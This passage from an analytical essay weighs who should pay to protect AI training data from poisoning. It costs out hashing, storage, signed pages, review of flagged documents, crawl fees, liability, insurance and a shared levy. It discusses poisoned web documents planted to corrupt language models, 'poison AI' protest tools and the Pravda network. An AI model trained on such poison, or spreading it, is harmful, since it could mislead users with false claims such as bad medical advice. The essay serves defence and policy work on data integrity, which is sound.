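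Checking a public dataset is different, because one competent team that publishes its findings can protect everyone who uses the dataset. But each developer would rather a competitor paid for the team. *Economics*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, traces many security failures to bad incentives like this one rather than to technical errors.

### What each part would cost

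Hashing is the cheapest part. The August crawl holds 360 tebibytes before compression, or about 396,000 gigabytes. In the benchmarks in Cloud Mercato's *State of the art of arm compute* (2025), a small machine rented from Amazon computed SHA-512, a close relative of SHA-256, at about 8.15 gigabytes a second. One such machine would need

396,000 ÷ 8.15 ≈ 48,600 seconds, or 13.5 hours.

At $1 an hour, more than a machine of this size usually costs, hashing the files would come to $13.50. Reading and unpacking them would take longer, but even if the whole job took ten times as long, the bill would be $135. For future crawls, Common Crawl could compute the stronger hash when it captures each page, as it already does with SHA-1.

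Storing the original bytes costs more. The compressed page captures from August take up 84.78 tebibytes, or 93 terabytes. Cloud companies charge roughly $20 per terabyte a month for storage that people can read at any time, so keeping the captures would cost about $22,000 a year. Amazon already hosts Common Crawl's archive for free. For many image datasets, copyright is a bigger obstacle than the price of storage.

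The cost of running a transparency log that records one root for each crawl is mostly part of an engineer's salary. Someone has to guard the signing key, and independent organisations have to act as witnesses, but the log needs almost no computing power.

For signatures on web pages, Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, provides a useful measurement. He designed a system in which a website checks who is crawling it and returns a signed receipt, and it added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request. At the higher figure, serving all 2.14 billion pages in the August crawl would take an extra 390 hours of processor time, spread over 40.2 million hosts. But if setting up each host took one hour of someone's time at $30 an hour, the labour would cost

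40.2 million × $30 ≈ $1.2 billion.

The real figure would be lower, because hosting companies could switch signatures on for many sites at once.

Checking a hash costs about as much as computing it, but looking for poison that was there from the start takes far more work. Even an unusually good detector could flag a million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. Reading each of those for a minute would take about 16,700 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $500,000, or 3,700 times the hashing bill.

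Poisoned documents are harder and more expensive to find in larger corpora. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, in which 250 poisoned documents would make up about three tokens in every billion. Screening all of that text with a small language model at 5 cents per million tokens would cost $5 million, not including the cost of reviewing what it flagged.

| Part | Rough cost | Mostly machines or people? |
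|---|---|---|
| Hashing one monthly crawl | $135 or less | Machines |
| Storing its original bytes | $22,000 a year | Machines |
| Running a log of crawl roots | Part of an engineer's salary | People |
| Setting up signatures on every host | Up to $1.2 billion, once | People |
| Reviewing a million flagged documents | $500,000 | People |
| Losing good data that fails a check | Unknown | Neither |

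Nobody can put a good price on the usable data that these checks discard, because most web text has no market price. The loss is serious for a list of image links, where most of the images still online may fail a hash check for innocent reasons. It is less serious for web text, since pipelines already discard most of it, though it could still be serious for a subject with few good pages.

### What site owners owe

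Only publishers can stop poisoned content before a crawler copies it. They can approve comments, secure their servers and renew their domains (usually $10 to $20 a year). These measures often make them the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Publishers also have their own reasons to take them, because spam and break-ins harm human readers too. Asking publishers to sign pages for the benefit of AI developers is harder to justify.

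Many site owners say they owe nothing to companies that copied their work without paying. They used to accept crawlers because search engines sent them visitors in return. Chowdhury collects figures from Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of more than 20% of the web. In mid-2026 Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for every visitor it sent to a site. OpenAI's fetched several hundred, and Anthropic's just under 2,000, down from 286,000 in January 2025. The figures may overstate the imbalance, because visits from apps often don't show where they came from, and because Cloudflare sells tools for charging and blocking crawlers, which gives it an interest in showing a large imbalance.

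AI answers can reduce traffic to websites even when people use a search engine. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Pew did not show that the summaries caused the difference.

Site owners have a convincing case against any duty to sign or inspect pages for someone else's training run, because the companies that train on those pages take them without asking. If governments imposed such a duty, many owners would probably block crawlers instead. Chowdhury describes an audit of 14,000 domains behind three large corpora. It found that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers spread to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. Owners set these restrictions in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers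 which pages to avoid. The file can't distinguish a commercial crawler from an archive or a researcher, so owners who blocked one often blocked the others.

Propagandists have no reason to block crawlers. If careful publishers do, a model will have fewer good sources on the subjects where false claims already face little competition.

The case for deliberately serving poison is much weaker. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes poisoning as a form of protest with a large risk of collateral damage. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of such tools into only two training datasets, Common Crawl and FineWeb, which universities and small developers use because they are free. Large companies can afford better filters than these users can.

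A protester could reply that developers are responsible for what they choose to train on. That is a fair defense of a maze that wastes a crawler's time after it ignored a request to stay away, but not of planting false medical advice, because a patient who follows the advice never copied anything from the protester.

### Volunteers, libraries and Wikipedia

Wikipedia can protect its snapshots with less work than thousands of developers would need to repair their own copies, and its volunteers already do the hardest part by undoing vandalism. It could copy articles in random order, or hold a snapshot for a day while editors correct it. Either change would help everyone who downloads the snapshot.

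Websites already bear the costs of serving crawlers, so they have less reason to do more provenance work for AI companies. According to slides by Wikimedia, bots account for 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps ready on servers around the world. Crawlers visit everything, so more of their requests go to the main data centres. Wikimedia also reports constant disruption and a heavy workload for the staff who maintain the system.

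Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that some companies have responded to crawlers with lawsuits, which isn't practical for many open-source projects. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Weinberg (2025) found that bots were also disrupting many but not all online museum and library collections, and that most institutions noticed the bots only when they affected the site.

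A little cooperation could reduce these costs. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy reports Cloudflare data suggesting that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. If a site published a hash for each page, a crawler could skip the pages it already had. The site would save money, which is a better reason for a small site to publish hashes than helping AI companies. Developers would also get a record of when each page changed. An attacker could publish false hashes for his own site, but he controls its content anyway.

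### Non-profit crawlers and dataset makers

Dataset makers should compute the hashes, because one list serves everyone who uses the dataset and saves each developer from repeating the work. They already handle every document, and only they can record what it looked like before later copying and filtering. A developer who starts from a copy that has already changed cannot recover the original.

Costs beyond hashing are harder to place on Common Crawl, which gives its data away and so can't recover them by raising its price. If it also had to review every suspicious page, or pay for harm caused by models that other people had trained, it might reasonably stop publishing. Developers with their own crawlers would carry on, but outsiders would lose the main archive they can search for poisoned data.

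A few cheap duties avoid this problem. A dataset maker can publish SHA-256 hashes, sign the root hash, record its processing steps and list known bad pages. For a large project, this might cost one engineer's salary, which a grant or a few donors could cover.

### Companies that train and sell models

The companies that sell models are the strongest candidates to pay, because they decide which data to use, test the result and earn money from it. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that of the parties the law can influence, AI businesses can prevent physical harm at the lowest cost. An anonymous attacker in another country could prevent the harm at no cost by not attacking, but a court may never find him.

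Model developers already have a legal reason to keep better records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes provenance as "the difference between a defensible position and a nine-figure settlement" in copyright disputes. A record of where each document came from would help with both copyright and poisoning, so developers would have some of this cost even if poisoning were not a concern.

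The main objection is that developers can't do many of the jobs cheaply. They can't renew a stranger's domain or moderate a newspaper's comments. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* similarly argues that the provider of an AI tool probably isn't the least-cost avoider when a user breaks securities law. That seems reasonable, since the user chooses to break the law. But with poisoned training data, the developer has chosen the data and the user usually knows nothing about it. A developer can also pay other people to do the jobs it can't do itself.

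Developers may still avoid paying for protection that also helps competitors. Reese and colleagues say organisations must vet their data sources and keep validating the data they use. Companies doing this alone would repeat much of the same work. Sharing it would be cheaper, as long as companies can't leave the most worried among them to pay for it all.

### Users and taxpayers

Users will probably end up paying through higher prices, but the amounts could be very small. If a developer with 10 million subscribers spent $3 million a year on data checks, the cost would be 30 cents per subscriber a year. Passing on the cost is easy to defend because the people who benefit would share it.

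Making users responsible for detecting poisoned data would be a mistake, because chatbot users can't inspect the training data. Many shoppers miss damage to a foil seal even though they can look at it. Logue argues that liability can't make consumers more careful, partly because of cognitive biases. A business that runs software agents can restrict what they do and should pay for those controls, but it can't search a developer's private corpus.

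Governments have a good reason to pay for protection that nobody can sell. Public money could support a log, an independent witness and researchers who look for poison in open datasets. Some attackers work for foreign governments, so this is also a matter of national security. The obvious objection is that taxpayers would subsidise very profitable companies. A government office that decided which websites count as poison would also have great power over political speech. It is therefore safer for governments to fund hashes and logs, which work the same way for every page, than an official blocklist.

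### Charging crawlers for each page

Crawl fees could give publishers a reason to cooperate. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a system in which a site owner sets a price and chooses which AI crawlers must pay it. In Chowdhury's version, a site could do this without an intermediary like Cloudflare. The signed receipt would list the crawler's operator, the declared purpose, the path of the page and the time. It wouldn't include a hash of the page, so it couldn't later prove what the site had served. Adding a hash looks easy, and it would give the crawler's operator provenance in return for the fee.

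Nobody knows what the fees would be. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) reports that most publishers have no transaction data yet, and uses $0.02 as a plausible price for the median article on a computer hardware site. Chowdhury's example charges $0.002 for training. At that lower price, the August crawl would have cost

2.14 billion × $0.002 ≈ $4.3 million.

At $0.02 it would have cost $43 million. Either cost could end a free monthly crawl. In Chowdhury's example, archives get free access, but AI companies could then take the pages from the archive instead of paying the publisher. Publishers would therefore want to charge the archive too.

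Paying for each page also rewards people who produce pages in bulk. At $0.02 a page, a crawler that fetched all 3.6 million articles the Pravda network published in 2024 would pay the network $72,000. The operator of a maze that generates endless nonsense could keep charging for as long as the crawler stayed. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), an economic model of AI search, finds that crawl payments keep the best publishers open for longer, but that prices favour quality only if the buyer can estimate a page's value and refuses to pay more. A crawler can't assess a page before fetching it, so it would have to rely on the site's history.

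Cloudflare is already moving away from this approach. Conroy calls crawling "a crude measure of value" and describes experiments with paying publishers when their work appears in search results. Those payments may help publishers survive, but they don't cover training data.

### Paying for influence, or for a better feed

Some researchers want to pay people according to how much their data influences a model. *ANML* (2026) proposes giving better sources more weight in training and more of the money. If the measurement of influence can be trusted, this would reward accurate pages and make it pointless to publish millions of bad ones.

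*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company could shift the measurement in its own favour. The researchers trained a small model on 20 books, treated 15 as works whose authors should be paid and five as free, and repeated the test with five different choices of free books. An independent party scored which passages had influenced each output. At first the authors received 72 cents of every dollar. After the researchers trained the model further on the authors' books and made it partly unlearn the free ones, the authors' share fell to 26 cents under one scoring method and 60 cents under another.

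This happens because the scores depend on how strongly each passage would still change the model. A passage the model has learnt well would change it less, so its score can fall even though the model relies on it more. After the extra training, another language model matched the first model's outputs to the authors' books more often. The training also made the first model worse at predicting new text from those books, so the company would give up some quality. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason not to base payments on scores that the paying company can influence.

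A paid data feed is simpler because the buyer and seller agree on a price and a product. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. In the 2024–2025 financial year, Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million and spent $4.4 million. Its revenue was only 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's total, but the service had repaid the money invested in it.

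A contract for such a feed could require signed files and a delay before release to leave time for correcting vandalism. This works for a source that many companies want and that has an organisation to negotiate for it, but not for a retired pharmacist with 20 good web pages. Wikimedia should also apply the same protections to its free snapshots, or researchers without a budget will be left with the version that is easiest to poison.

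### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay after harm has happened, in the hope that it will spend money on prevention first. Lawfare explains that product liability is meant to encourage precautions that cost less than the harm they avoid, and that for medicines it works alongside regulators such as the FDA. The rule a court chooses would make a big difference to poisoned models:

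- Negligence: Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of this approach for developers of large general-purpose models. A developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Skipping a $135 hash check would look careless, but missing 250 fluent documents in a billion might not.
- Manufacturing defects: Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data in this way. American law can hold a maker responsible for such defects even if it was careful, so the developer might have to pay in both cases.
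- No-fault liability: Logue would make manufacturers and businesses that deploy AI pay for all physical injuries arising from its use. This would cover a patient whom a poisoned medical system injured, but not a company that lost its files.

Herbosch's comparison fits poisoned data better than the Tylenol case does. Someone tampered with Tylenol after it left the factory, which helps explain why courts were reluctant to blame the maker. Poisoned text gets into a model while the developer is still making it, so it is more like a contaminated ingredient. A drug company has to check its ingredients even when a supplier's criminal employee poisoned them.

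Victims would still struggle to prove that a planted document caused their loss, because the developer holds the training data. A developer might keep fewer records so that nobody could use them against it. Courts can discourage this by assuming that missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets courts presume a product is defective when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

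Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could halt the software industry's fast growth. This objection is stronger against no-fault liability for every harm than against a rule that prohibits skipping cheap checks.

Insurance could replace occasional huge losses with regular premiums, and insurers could charge less to developers who check hashes and keep records. But insurers base premiums on past losses, and there is little history of losses from poisoned web data. One bad corpus could also affect many models, so an insurer might face all its claims in the same month. Insurance will probably become available only after developers keep good records, rather than prompting them to start.

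### A shared fund, or a condition of sale

A levy on large developers would deal with companies that wait for others to pay. Europe's medicine database, which manufacturers fund, is a working example. A modest organisation for training data might need:

- $1 million for five staff
- $0.3 million to store a year of monthly crawls
- $1 million for two reviews of a million flagged documents

That comes to $2.3 million a year, less than a third of what Wikimedia's paid feeds earned. Even if the true cost is several times higher, 20 large companies could easily pay it. Deciding who pays would be harder than finding the money. A levy on revenue would miss a company that gives its models away, while a levy on training compute would charge an unprofitable developer as much as a profitable one. Companies in countries with no levy would benefit without paying.

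Governments could also demand hashes, processing records and a promise to report poisoned data as conditions of buying a chatbot. The supplier could include the cost in its price, and would probably use the same records for its other customers. This needs no new regulator, but it affects only companies that want government contracts. Long paperwork would favour large suppliers, so the conditions should focus on checks that a computer can do.

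### Packaging had a price to raise

The packaging rule worked financially because manufacturers paid first and could recover a small sum on each of about 2 billion packages. In Hamm's survey, only one of the companies that planned not to raise prices gave a figure. It expected to absorb 2 to 3 cents a package. Because the rule applied to every manufacturer, none lost customers to a cheaper competitor without seals.

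Sellers of AI models are in much the same position. They have subscribers and business customers, and a common rule would raise every seller's costs at once. Makers of free datasets are in a different position. More downloads make the seals more valuable to the public but bring in no money to pay for them.

The company that filled the capsules also sealed and sold them, but with training data, different organisations often do these jobs. A rule copied directly from medicine would therefore put the cost on the wrong organisation. Some of the money from selling the model has to reach the people who look after the data, through a levy, a contract or a grant.

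### What a mandate would do to small developers

Some costs are the same for a small developer as for a large one. A $500,000 review would add 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million training project, but it would cost five times the entire budget of a $100,000 university project. Requiring every developer to pay for one could reduce competition for the largest companies and leave fewer outside researchers able to study how poisoning works.

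Even a student can afford to run hash checks, and they cost less still if the dataset maker has already computed the hashes. It would be reasonable to require every commercial developer to check published hashes and record which version of a dataset it used, and to require human reviews only from the developers of the largest models. Those developers should share what they find, since a small developer can remove a known bad page for almost nothing.

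Someone who publishes an open dataset for free should have to describe it honestly and correct the list of hashes when an error is found, but shouldn't have to guarantee that every page is harmless. A company that builds a paid product from the dataset is better placed to give that guarantee, or to decide that the data isn't good enough to sell. If the company wants a more thorough check than the publisher can afford, it can pay for one and publish the results.
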